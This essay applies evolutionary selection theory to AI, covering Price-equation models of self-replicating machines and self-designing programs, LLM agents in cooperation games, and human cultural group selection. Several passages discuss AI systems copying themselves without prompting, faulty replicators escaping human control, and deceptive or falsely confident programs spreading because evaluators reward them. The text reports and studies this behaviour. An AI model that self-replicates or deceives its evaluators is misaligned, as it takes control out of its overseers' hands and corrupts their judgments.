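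In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry took up Hendrycks's concern in *PNAS*. Szathmáry helped develop the theory of major evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to animals, in which things that had reproduced separately began to reproduce as a whole. The three suggest that AI could bring another change in the units of evolution. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they recommend restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material. They also distinguish breeder scenarios, where people set the criteria and control the copying, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates this distinction with his own. He counts today's automated searches for better prompts and models as breeding, because people define the benchmarks.

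Boudry also objected in *PNAS* that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry exaggerate how close uncontrolled evolution is. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can apply it.

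Part of the reply concerns AI systems that have copied themselves without explicit prompting, which the assumption of obedience excludes. The point about testing is harder to dismiss, because owners can select only for what they can observe. Two mathematical models show how much can depend on this limit.

### Machines that make more machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy that uses machines and electricity to produce consumer goods and new machines. Each firm runs one machine, which lasts for one period. The firm can't edit the machine's code, but it chooses how much electricity $e$ to buy, which yields $f(e)$ units of output. The machine's AI turns the first $h$ units into new machines with the same code and the rest into consumer goods, where $h$ is a number in that code.

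To keep the number of machines constant, each must make exactly one replacement, so the efficient code has $h = 1$. If the usual amount of electricity yields 1.5 units of output, an efficient machine makes one new machine and 0.5 units of goods. Suppose a copying error creates a few machines with $h = 1.1$, which make 1.1 machines and 0.4 units of goods each. If buyers can't tell them from the efficient ones, their number grows by 10% every generation, while the number of efficient machines stays constant.

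The Price equation takes a simple form here. The trait is $h$, and so is fitness, because $h$ is the number of copies that a machine leaves. The selection term is therefore the covariance of $h$ with itself:

$$\Delta\bar h = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,h)}{\bar h} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{\bar h}$$

Because a variance is never negative, the average of $h$ keeps rising as long as machines differ, all get the same electricity, and none has an $h$ above its total output.

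Firms may have no reason to stop this. When a new machine sells for the same price as a unit of goods, a firm's revenue is $f(e)$ however the machine splits its output between new machines and goods. A firm with a faulty machine earns the same as its competitors, and only consumers lose.

If buyers can read the code, they can pay a different price for each kind of machine. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient and stable equilibrium then exists. In their example, machines with $h$ above 1 sell for nothing. A firm that owns one can earn money only from its goods, so it buys too little electricity for the machine to make more than one copy. But transparency doesn't guarantee this outcome, because there is another equilibrium in which all machines have the same price even though buyers can see the difference. The faulty machines spread in that equilibrium.

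If buyers know nothing about the code, the economy has two kinds of equilibrium. One is efficient but unstable, for the reason already given. In the other, machines make only more machines, and people consume nothing. This one is stable because machines already put all their output into copies, so no mutant can make more.

The most realistic case lies in between. Buyers see the number of copies that a machine's maker produced, plus a random error between $-a$ and $a$. Efficient machines make one copy, so any reading between $1-a$ and $1+a$ looks normal. Suppose buyers respond as harshly as they can and scrap every machine with an abnormal reading. If $G(x)$ is the probability that the error is at most $x$, machines with $h$ above 1 (but below total output) still multiply by

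$$h\,G(1+a-h)$$

At $h = 1$ this equals 1. Just above 1, the number of copies rises in proportion to $h$, while the risk of an abnormal reading rises much more slowly, because the model assumes that errors close to the maximum are rare. Some machines with $h$ slightly above 1 must therefore outgrow the efficient ones. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless buyers can observe the code perfectly, the only stable equilibrium is the one with no consumption. This holds however accurate the signals are, that is, however small $a$ becomes.

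Greater accuracy slows the spread of faulty machines. Suppose larger errors are steadily rarer, up to a maximum of 0.1. Even with scrapping, the best-placed faulty machines gain about 0.5% per generation on the efficient ones, so they need about 140 generations to double their relative numbers. If the maximum error is 0.01, they need about 14,000 generations.

The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, which the theorem rules out, a machine with $h = 1.01$ would give an abnormal reading 5% of the time, and scrapping would shrink its line by 4% per generation. Buyers in the model see only one reading for each machine. Real buyers may know which software version a machine runs, and they could detect a small excess by averaging thousands of readings from that version. Ely and Szentes also don't trace the transition from the efficient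 economy to the one without consumption, so their result doesn't show how much time people would have to intervene.

Whether the model breaks the assumption of obedience depends on what the owner asked for. If the owner ordered one new machine and 0.5 units of goods, a machine with $h = 1.1$ disobeys, even though the cause is only a copying error. If the owner ordered the highest possible profit, and machines and goods sell at the same price, the same machine carries out the order perfectly. Obedience therefore does not protect against traits that owners have no reason to mention. For the traits they do mention, obedience has to survive every round of copying, because selection can amplify errors too small for buyers to notice.

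### Successors designed by AI

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models evolution in which deliberate design replaces copying errors. Each AI program proposes its own successors, which may have little in common with it. A program's fitness, $f$, is the amount of computing power people choose to give its successors.

Harris derives the Price equation and then takes fitness itself as the trait. If $f'$ is the average fitness of the successors that a program designs, then

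$$\Delta\bar f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f} + \frac{\mathrm{E}\big[f\,(f'-f)\big]}{\bar f}$$

When successors are exact copies, the transmission term is zero and average fitness can't fall. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, and Ely and Szentes's machines are an example. When programs redesign their successors, the transmission term can have either sign and can easily outweigh the selection term.

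Fitness therefore doesn't have to rise. In the extreme case where every program designs exactly one successor, people have nothing to choose between, so the selection term is zero and fitness could halve in every generation. Harris concedes that it seems odd for a capable AI to design worse successors, but a temporary loss might be a necessary step towards a better design.

Even random copying errors can keep the fittest variant from winning. A variant that reproduces fast, but whose mutants mostly fail, can lose to a slower one whose mutants do nearly as well as their parent. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. In the same way, a prompt that works very well until somebody rewords it could lose to one that works less well but still works after rewording.

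To measure long-run success, Harris defines the lineage exponent. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the resources held by all descendants of program $n$ after $s$ generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

This is the growth factor per generation over the very long run. In other words, it is the geometric mean, across generations, of the descendants' average fitness. (If growth alternates between fast and slow over ever longer periods, the limit doesn't exist, and Harris uses upper and lower bounds instead.)

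Suppose two programs start with equal resources. The first has a fitness of 3, but all of its descendants have a fitness of 1. The second has a fitness of 1, but all of its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation the first lineage holds 75% of all resources, and a one-period Price equation shows strong selection in its favour. After ten generations it holds 0.6%. The second lineage wins in the long run because its lineage exponent is 2 and the first's is 1, despite the first's faster initial growth. An owner who picks configurations by their latest results could therefore choose one whose lineage later loses.

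Exponents can only fall or stay the same from one generation to the next, because a program's lineage includes the lineages of all its descendants. If all the exponents exist, any line whose exponent drops below the founder's will eventually shrink to a negligible share, even if it is growing quickly at the time.

Harris gives a condition that ensures high fitness in the long run. Each program must have a fixed minimum chance $\eta$ of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only exact copies of itself. If reachable fitness also has an upper bound $f^*$, average fitness converges to $f^*$. The best locked lines found so far keep growing at their own rate because redesign can no longer lower their fitness. Eventually, nearly the whole population consists of locked copies.

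Under a weaker condition, where each program only has a chance $\eta$ of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness may swing up and down forever. Its long-run geometric mean is at least $\eta f^*$, which is only 5% of the maximum fitness $f^*$ when $\eta$ is 5%.

An owner with obedient AI could come close to locking by ordering it to archive every version and keep running some of the archived copies. But the condition also requires that a locked copy's fitness never change, which is doubtful in a market because customers may stop paying for last year's model once a rival offers a better one.

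### When evaluators reward appearances

High fitness is good for people only if they allocate computing power to programs that serve them. Harris considers evaluators who reward both real capability and deception, which makes a program's fitness the sum of a contribution from each, $f = f_C + f_D$. He assumes that the two contributions evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum.

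The Price equation shows how this starts. The selection term for deception is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,f_D)}{\bar f} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_D) + \mathrm{Cov}(f_C,f_D)}{\bar f}$$

If capable programs are no more or less deceptive than others, the covariance on the right is zero, and selection favours deception whenever programs differ in it. Even a small advantage is enough for deception to spread. If two equally capable programs have exact copies as successors, and deception raises the fitness of one from 1 to 1.02, that program's share of resources grows from 1% to 7% after 100 generations and to more than 99% after 500.

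The result would change if deception also put programs at a disadvantage. Evaluators might catch some deceptive programs and cut their resources, or programs that are good at deceiving people might be worse at their jobs. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs could still learn to exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators.

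If AI is obedient, no program sets out to deceive its owner or designs a successor that does. But Harris's argument is about mechanisms, and he avoids attributing intentions to programs. An obedient AI might report uncertain results in a confident style because nobody told it otherwise. If evaluators mistake confidence for skill, that style will spread as deception does in the model, even if no system has aims of its own.

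The model omits strategic behaviour and communication between AI systems. It also treats descent as a tree, so programs can't combine code from different lineages. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues expect that evolvable AI could find useful code elsewhere and adopt it, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance. A lineage exponent would mean little if the most successful traits kept moving between lineages.

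### Populations that run on one model

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested how the choice of model affects selection among AI agents. Four models wrote strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. Agents with these attitudes then competed in populations of 12, each population using strategies from a single model. More successful agents were more likely to reproduce and replace others, until one attitude took over. Each condition had 500 runs.

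Zúñiga Bolívar asked for the strategies with three kinds of prompt. A direct prompt described the game, a disguised one presented it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and a third had the model criticise and rewrite its first answer. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over when they made up eight of the original twelve. If attitudes made no difference to success, the figure would be 67%, their starting share.

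| Model | Direct prompt | Disguised game | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

Aggression did worse than chance in every case. It did better when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake, since an accidental defection can end cooperation between two agents who would otherwise have continued it. With these errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 77% with the disguised game, the highest figure in the study. GPT-5.4 Mini had the most cooperative result, with cooperators taking over in 70% of runs after self-criticism.

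Those two figures come from different conditions. The 77% is for populations with an aggressive majority and random mistakes, where GPT-5.4 Mini reached 66% with the same prompt. The 70% is for populations with equal numbers of each attitude and no mistakes, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 47% with the same prompt. The differences between models are real but smaller than they appear from the headline figures.

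Zúñiga Bolívar says the model's provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome, but the table gives reason to doubt this. Averaged over the prompts, the models differ by at most 21 percentage points, while the direct prompt differs from the other two by about 27 points on average. Two models from the same provider, Google, also differ from each other. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that some of the differences may reflect programming ability, because each model translated its own strategies into code.

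Every agent in a population used the same model, so the model was part of the environment in which they competed, and selection could act only on attitudes. A population that mixed Gemini and GPT agents could show whether one model displaces another, but Zúñiga Bolívar didn't test such a mix. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, the simulation of 512 users mentioned earlier, users can copy each other's choice of model.

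### Rival owners with the same model

Many competing owners already rent the same few models. With obedient AI, this doesn't make them all behave alike, because the same model can carry out opposite orders. Write the conduct of firm $i$ as $z_i = o_i + m$, where $o_i$ is the part that depends on the owner's instructions and $m$ is what the model does where the instructions leave room. If all firms use one model, $m$ doesn't vary between them, and the Price equation becomes

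$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,o)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta o)}{\bar w} + \Delta m$$

Selection among the firms can act on their instructions but not on the model's defaults. If those defaults change, the average changes by the same amount, and the whole change falls in the Price equation's transmission term.

Suppose ten equally large insurers let AI decide doubtful claims. Five use a model that pays 40% of these claims, and the other five use one that pays 20%. Over a year, the generous insurers stay the same size while the strict ones grow by 10%. Selection lowers the average payment rate from 30% to 29.5%. If all ten had used the generous model, selection would have had no effect on the rate. But an update that made this model pay only 35% would have lowered the average by five points at once, about ten times as much as the year of selection in the first case, without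 any insurer growing faster than another.

Updates don't always reach all users at once. Pilgrim and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime, so its users get a new model only when they switch versions. A firm that has downloaded a model's weights can run them indefinitely, like a locked copy in Harris's theory. Defaults change fastest among firms that always rent the newest version.

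When there are several models, selection between them still occurs, because owners switch suppliers and some suppliers' customers grow faster than others'. As with the restrained configuration in the example of the eight owners, a model's growth may reflect who uses it rather than how good it is. An owner who chooses a model for one trait also gets its others. For example, an insurer that switches to a model with better fraud detection also gets that model's defaults for doubtful claims, unless it gives instructions about them. In the arithmetic experiment, accuracy and token use rose and fell together even in the runs without selection, so the link came from the model itself. If a whole industry used that model, pressure to cut costs could lower accuracy at every firm.

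Sharing a model also makes owners' results correlated. The reckless owners described earlier multiplied their capital by 1.7 or 0.5 each year, independently of one another. In a very large group, good and bad results would average out, and total capital would grow about 6.7-fold in 20 years. If the same model makes the same bets for all of them, they have their good and bad years together, and after ten of each the group has 20% of its original capital left.

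Common shocks are central to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). In the paper's model, instances of one AI lineage act independently but face the same environment, which makes hedging valuable. The paper's model leaves out selection by the organisations that develop and deploy AI. Owners might abandon a reckless AI model after its first bad year or adopt it after its first good one.

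## Competition between groups and cooperation inside them

Multilevel selection predicts that the harder groups compete, the more common members who help their group should become. In the example of the two partnerships, raising the value of a good name from 0.8 to 1.0 widened firm A's lead over firm B, and restraint became more common instead of holding steady. Competition between firms might therefore favour cooperation as well as ruthlessness. But people and AI agents may also become more helpful just because a rival has appeared, before any group has grown or shrunk, and that isn't selection between groups.

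### Trust in competitive industries

Cultural group selection is the theory that cooperative norms spread because groups with them outcompeted groups without them. Free riders always threaten such norms, so the theory implies that cooperation lasts only where groups still compete. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, tested this on firms, which compete constantly and need staff to help the firm in ways that leave them somewhat worse off. They measured cooperativeness with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted. Earlier experiments had linked the answers to people's own trustworthiness and to how others had treated them.

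Their first evidence comes from a 2004 survey of about 610 American workers in 107 industries. They measured competition by the share of an industry's sales made by firms outside its 50 largest, which was 87% for used-car dealers and about 1% for makers of chocolate from cacao beans. Where this share was 10 percentage points higher, workers were 1.9 points more likely to trust others. There was no clear link among workers new to the labour market, but it grew with years of experience, which the researchers had to estimate from age and schooling. This suggests that the link doesn't arise simply because trusting people choose competitive industries.

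A second test used changes in banking law. From the 1970s, American states began to admit banks from other states, each at a different time. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust had shown no trend before the reforms but began to rise about four years after them. The preferred estimate is that trust rose by 1.6 percentage points a year, which is a lot when only about 40% of people trusted others. The reforms also raised incomes, but higher incomes probably don't explain the result, since trust didn't rise when rising oil prices made oil-rich states richer.

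The German data follow the same workers over time. About a quarter of the 9,103 observations involve someone who changed industry between two surveys five years apart. Francois and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and near 0 when there are many small firms. Moving to an industry with an index 0.1 lower was associated with a 4.5-percentage-point rise in the chance of trusting others. Workers who made such moves had not been growing more trusting beforehand, and their incomes didn't rise faster than other movers' incomes.

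Firms with trusting staff seem very unlikely to have outgrown the others fast enough to produce the American rise. Suppose the share of trusting workers has a standard deviation of 10 points across firms, and so a variance of 0.01. For differences in growth to add 1.6 points a year, the slope of relative growth on that share would have to be 1.6. A firm with a share 10 points above average would need to grow 16% faster than average every year, and its new recruits would have to be as trusting as its existing staff. The more productive manufacturers in the studies described earlier had little advantage by comparison.

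Most of the rise therefore probably came from workers changing their minds, as the German workers did. If the units are people, this is transmission. Francois and colleagues define selection more broadly, to include groups imitating successful groups and newcomers adopting the norms of the group they join. If the units are norms, a norm that newcomers adopt is being selected, but the surveys don't record whose norms anyone adopted. The bank result also fits more than one theory. The same three economists had reported it in *Competition Builds Trust* (2011) and explained it with an economic model.

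### A rival pair in the laboratory

Francois and colleagues also ran an experiment in Paris with 220 people, mostly students. Players met in pairs, and each had 10 euros to keep or put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally, so a player got back only 0.75 euros for each euro contributed. Players changed partners after every round and usually played 19 rounds. In the competitive version, a pair received its share of the pot only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair.

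The median contribution fell from about 2 euros to less than 1 without competition, but with competition it started just below 5 euros and soon rose above 6. Afterwards, 67% of the players who had competed said that people can be trusted, compared with 51% of the others. This gap looks less certain in the supplementary analysis. It is 14.6 points after adjustment for age, education, gender and marital status, but the unadjusted gap of 12.2 points is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

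Players who happened to meet generous partners contributed more in later rounds and were more likely to trust people at the end. Generous rivals had the same effect, although a rival's generosity could only cost a player money. Francois and colleagues conclude that players were learning what other people are like, not just feeling pleased with their winnings. They argue that many people will cooperate if they expect others to, and that competition between groups gives them enough good experiences to form that expectation.

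The rival explanation is that players followed their incentives. Suppose everyone else contributes all 10 euros. In the ordinary game, a player who holds back 1 euro ends the round with 15.25 euros instead of 15. In the competitive game, holding back 1 euro makes the pair lose to its rivals, and the player ends with just that euro, so even a selfish player would contribute everything. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (2008) also attributes a similar result to incentives, because competition aligns individuals' interests with those of their group, even when the groups change every round. Smith (2020) reviews the wider theory in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* and doubts that people adopt group norms without question, since they seem to judge and shape norms for self-interested reasons.

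Incentives explain the contributions better than they explain the trust, since nobody earned anything by saying that people can be trusted.

### Cooperation before any group disappears

An experiment in Valencia actually removed groups from play. Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, put 168 students into groups of four. Each unit a student put into the group account paid half a unit to every member. One set of groups knew from the start that the lowest-earning third of groups would have to stop playing after ten rounds.

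These students contributed 92% of their money in the first ten rounds, compared with 35% in the ordinary game. When the lowest-earning individuals faced removal instead of the lowest-earning groups, students contributed 36%. When groups learned how they ranked but nobody faced removal, the figure was 42%, which was not significantly different from the ordinary game. (Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, did find that comparison with another group was enough to raise cooperation.)

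Despite the paper's title, selection can't explain the 92%, because groups reached that figure before any of them had disappeared. Removing the losing groups changed little, since they had contributed almost as much as the winners. The selection term in the Price equation requires variance, and under the threat of removal, contributions varied very little between groups.

The second ten rounds give a better way to tell the two explanations apart. Once the threat was over, the surviving groups' contributions fell from 85% to 28%. If removing groups had left behind a population of committed cooperators, they should have gone on cooperating. The groups' average contribution over those rounds was still well above that of the ordinary game, but by the last round the difference was no longer statistically significant.

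### AI agents in groups of 4 and 64

The simulation of 512 users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, first published in February 2026, comes closer to testing selection. Its agents have no information about rival groups and can't rewrite their strategies. The mix of strategies changes from one generation to the next mainly because users copy one another.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies. Each model received the rules of a game and a request for a strategy with either a collective attitude, described by a word such as "altruistic", or a selfish one, described by a word such as "opportunistic". The model wrote the strategy in ordinary language, then turned it into code that a user could inspect before deploying. The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in total.

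Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones. In the public-goods game, contributions double and the whole group shares the result equally. In the collective-risk game, each player can give up 1 unit to help prevent a disaster, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half do so. In the common-pool game, players harvest a shared stock lightly or heavily, and heavy harvesting leaves less of it to regrow.

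In every generation, the simulation formed random groups until each user had played at least four games. Each user then looked at one other user's earnings and might copy that person's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had earned the same amount. It rose to only 73% if the other user had earned more by the largest possible margin, and fell to only 27% if the other user had earned less by that margin. Users couldn't see each other's code, so someone who copied received a new strategy written by the copied model with the copied attitude.

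The table shows averages over 100 runs, taken near the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare is the total earnings of all players, scaled from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
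| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

If earnings had no effect on copying, random changes would keep the two attitudes at about 50% each. Selfish users took over in all three games when groups were large. Small groups preserved much of the collective attitude in the public-goods and common-pool games, but not in the collective-risk game.

Small groups differ more from one another than large groups do. If half of all users are collective and groups form at random, the collective share has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points among groups of 4 but only 6 points among groups of 64. One in 16 groups of 4 is wholly collective, whereas a wholly collective group of 64 will practically never occur. The between-group share of the variance, $F$, is about 1/4 for groups of 4 and 1/64 for groups of 64, so selection between groups has much less variation to act on when groups are large.

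This difference in variance isn't enough by itself to sustain cooperation. Suppose each player either always contributes or never does. In one round of the public-goods game, contributing costs 1 unit and adds 2 to the group's total, so the threshold $bF > c$ requires $F$ to be above 1/2. Even groups of 4 fall short, because $bF$ equals $2/n$ for random groups of $n$ players. That is also the amount a contributor gets back from each unit they contribute, so the low between-group variance of large groups and the low return to their contributors are the same obstacle.

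Cooperation probably survived in groups of 4 because the strategies reacted to one another. A typical collective strategy from Claude always contributes if at least half of the other players contributed in the previous round. In a group of 4, a player who stops contributing can bring the number of contributors below that threshold and lose the others' contributions for several rounds, whereas one player in a group of 64 rarely makes a difference. Conditional strategies therefore reduce the private gain from defecting and widen the earnings gap between cooperative and uncooperative groups, but mostly when groups are small.

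The collective-risk game gives cooperative groups no such advantage. Once half the players have contributed, every further contribution is wasted. Four players earn 10 units in total in a round if two of them contribute, but only 8 if all four do. Collective strategies tended to contribute too much, so a selfish player could join them and keep its unit without harming the group. Variation between groups doesn't help contributors if the groups with the most contributors aren't the most successful.

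In the common-pool game with groups of 4, the choice of model mattered more to selection than the choice between collective and selfish strategies. About 84% of users ended up with Gemini, 43% with its collective strategies and 41% with its selfish ones. Gemini's selfish strategies also kept the stock healthy in small groups, so welfare could reach 91% even though nearly half of all users had asked for selfishness. Groups of 64 reached only about 50% even when every member used Gemini's collective strategies, so a user who chose Gemini for its small-group results would do worse than expected in large groups.

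### AI agents told about a rival team

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (*Super-additive cooperation*, 2024) used models and an experiment with people to argue that neither repeated dealings nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation by itself. The two together can, and their combined effect is larger than that of either alone. Tonini and Galke (*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, 2025) looked for the same pattern in AI agents by giving them a rival group in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

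Each tournament had six agents running on the same model. In the first condition, every agent played every other agent, and each agent's goal was the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other, and the goal was the highest team score. In the third, agents belonged to teams, played both teammates and rivals, and had to seek the highest personal and team scores. Tonini and Galke named the two moves "action_a" and "action_b" in the prompts to avoid suggesting that either was nicer. They ran each condition five times with each of three small open models.

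| Model | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Each figure is the share of moves that were cooperative. Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, as the theory predicts. Cogito did not, and it also did worst on questions about the game.

The comparison is flawed because agents in the second condition never met a teammate. In the combined condition, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates, and agents cooperated more in those. If Phi-4 agents still cooperated with rivals 13% of the time and all matches were equally long, cooperating with teammates 88% of the time would be enough to produce the overall 43%. The average would then be higher only because some matches were between teammates.

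Tonini and Galke also looked at first moves, when agents didn't know whom they were facing. Phi-4 cooperated on 43% of first moves in the combined condition and on 29% in each of the other conditions. But an unknown opponent had a 40% chance of being a teammate in the combined condition, whereas it was always a rival in the team-only condition.

Agents were also following instructions when they helped a teammate. Under the scores in the prompt, two teammates who cooperate earn 6 points for their team, while one defection reduces this to 5 and two reduce it to 2. To maximize the team's score, an agent should therefore cooperate whatever its teammate does. Biologists need a theory to explain why animals sacrifice themselves for others, but such sacrifice followed a change to one line of the prompt in *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), where agents use energy for every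 token they generate and shut down if they run out. When their goal was to maximize the group's total energy instead of their own, they began donating energy to revive others, sometimes shutting down themselves as a result.

Neither experiment let successful agents leave more copies, so neither could show selection. The agents responded to goals and opponents, as the students in Valencia responded to a threat. In the donor game of Vallinder and Hughes, agents did pass on strategies, but groups did not compete. An experiment on multilevel selection among AI agents would need both inheritance and competition between groups. It could copy whole teams in proportion to their scores, leave rivals out of the prompts, and test whether agents in later generations still helped their teammates after the competition ended.

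### Benefits to outsiders

In a firm with one owner and obedient AI agents, cooperation inside the group no longer depends on competition between groups. The owner can order all of the agents to share information and help each other, and none of them has a private interest in free riding. The dilemma remains in a partnership like firm A, where each agent serves a different partner.

Cooperation that helps a group may not help outsiders, and it can harm them. Eckel and colleagues quote Darwin's remark that a tribe with many courageous, sympathetic and faithful members "would succeed better and conquer the other".

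In the Paris game, more cooperation can leave people poorer on average. Suppose one pair contributes 12 of its 20 euros and its rivals contribute 13. The first pair keeps 8 euros and gets nothing from its pot, while the second keeps 7 and receives 19.5. The four players end up with 34.5 euros in total, but they would have had 40 if nobody had contributed. Böhm and Rockenbach describe the same problem in earlier research, where conflict between groups raised cooperation inside them but reduced overall efficiency. Average earnings rose in the experiment reported in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, however, so competition doesn't have to make people poorer. Much depends on whether the losing group's efforts are wasted.

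Suppose a company's sales agents tell each other which customers will accept a high price. This is cooperation by any of the measures in these experiments, and it may help the company outgrow a rival whose agents keep such information to themselves, but those customers pay more. Selection between firms favours kindness to outsiders only where that kindness helps the firm grow, as when customers avoid a firm that charges hidden fees. People who live beside a factory and buy nothing from it have no such influence.

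Francois and colleagues asked about trust in people in general, not in coworkers, so some of the goodwill that human workers learn in competitive firms may extend to strangers. They didn't measure how those workers treated customers or neighbours. Obedient AI makes such spillover less likely, since its owner can order it to help coworkers and bargain hard with everyone else. Among the models that Tonini and Galke tested, Phi-4 scored highest on the questions about the game and showed the largest gap between how it treated teammates and rivals.

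## Coalitions and nations: restraint in AI development

An agreement to slow AI development puts its members at a disadvantage, while outsiders share the benefits without slowing down. Selection can favour it only if the groups that keep it grow relative to the others despite this disadvantage. Lewontin's conditions must then hold for whole groups, so coalitions or nations must differ in restraint, stay different for long enough, and grow or shrink because of the difference. Much of the evidence on whether groups meet these conditions comes from small societies, where whole groups have often disappeared.

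### Clans in New Guinea

When a New Guinea clan lost a war to its neighbours, it often ceased to exist, and most of its members moved in with relatives in other clans. In *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out how often this happened. According to their figures, which Peter Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6% and 31.3% of an ethnic group's clans died out in each generation, with a median of 16.7%. For the Mae Enga, one of their strongest cases, the rate was 18% per 25-year generation.

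*Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016) reports an estimate by Soltis and colleagues that, at such rates, a trait that benefits its group could spread to most groups in 500 to 1,000 years. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If clans without the trait die out at the median rate, clans with it never do, and offshoots of the survivors fill the gaps, the ratio of clans with the trait to clans without it grows by 20% per generation. The trait then takes about 800 years to go from 5% of clans to 95%. Clans also lose wars for reasons unrelated to the trait, which would slow its spread.

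When a clan collapsed, its people usually survived and took refuge with other clans. If the refugees adopted their hosts' customs, the losing customs disappeared with the clan. If they kept their own, the surviving clans became more mixed, which reduced the differences between clans that selection could act on. Something similar happens when an AI company fails and its researchers take jobs with its rivals.

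Turchin points out that clans are nested within tribes, dialect groups and whole peoples with their own languages. Each of these larger groups dies out less often than the one below it. New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole peoples rarely replaced each other. Turchin attributes this to the mountains and forests, which kept wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, a few expanding peoples spread their languages over thousands of kilometres. A high death rate among small groups is therefore weak evidence of a high death rate among the larger groups that contain them. AI companies could come and go quickly while the nations they belong to stay the same.

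Whole societies sometimes displace one another. In the nineteenth century, the Nuer of southern Sudan expanded at the expense of the Dinka. Richerson and colleagues cite Raymond Kelly's argument that the Nuer's bride-price customs led them to count kin over more generations. They could therefore assemble larger forces, so they won more fights and absorbed the Dinka they defeated.

### How much societies differ

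Selection between groups also requires the groups to differ. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) compared cultural and genetic differences between societies using $F$, the between-group share of the variance. They measured cultural differences using answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. Richerson and colleagues report that cultural $F$ was about ten times genetic $F$ between neighbouring groups that might compete. When $F$ rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the threshold for a trait that harms its bearers falls from 99 times the harm to nine times.

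Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, measured $F$ for 49 social norms among 759 members of four herding peoples in Kenya and collected estimates from other studies. The last column of the table applies the earlier threshold to their figures.

| Groups compared | $F$ | Required ratio of between-group slope to within-group cost |
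|---|---|---|
| Clans or territorial sections of one Kenyan people | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
| Different Kenyan peoples | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10 to 4 |
| Different countries | 0.10 to 0.20 | 9 to 4 |
| Groups inside one country | up to 0.12 | 7 or more |
| Neighbouring peoples in the Congo, genetic $F$ | at most 0.002 | 499 or more |

Countries differ from one another about as much as the Kenyan peoples do, but some groups within a country differ nearly as much as countries do. On this evidence, nations are not obviously better candidates for the unit of selection than regions or religions.

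The herders also heard stories in which one character could help or harm a stranger. When the $F$ between the two characters' groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a herder would endorse cooperation nearly halved. Handley and Mathew take this as a sign that competition between cultures shaped the norms. Geographic distance had no significant effect in their analysis, but distance and cultural difference were strongly correlated (0.93), so it's hard to be confident about which one matters.

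The Rendille, a small and militarily weak people, were an exception, endorsing cooperation with the stronger Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have settled on this policy by deliberation. If so, groups can form alliances on purpose without first becoming culturally alike, much as companies or governments do when they sign an agreement.

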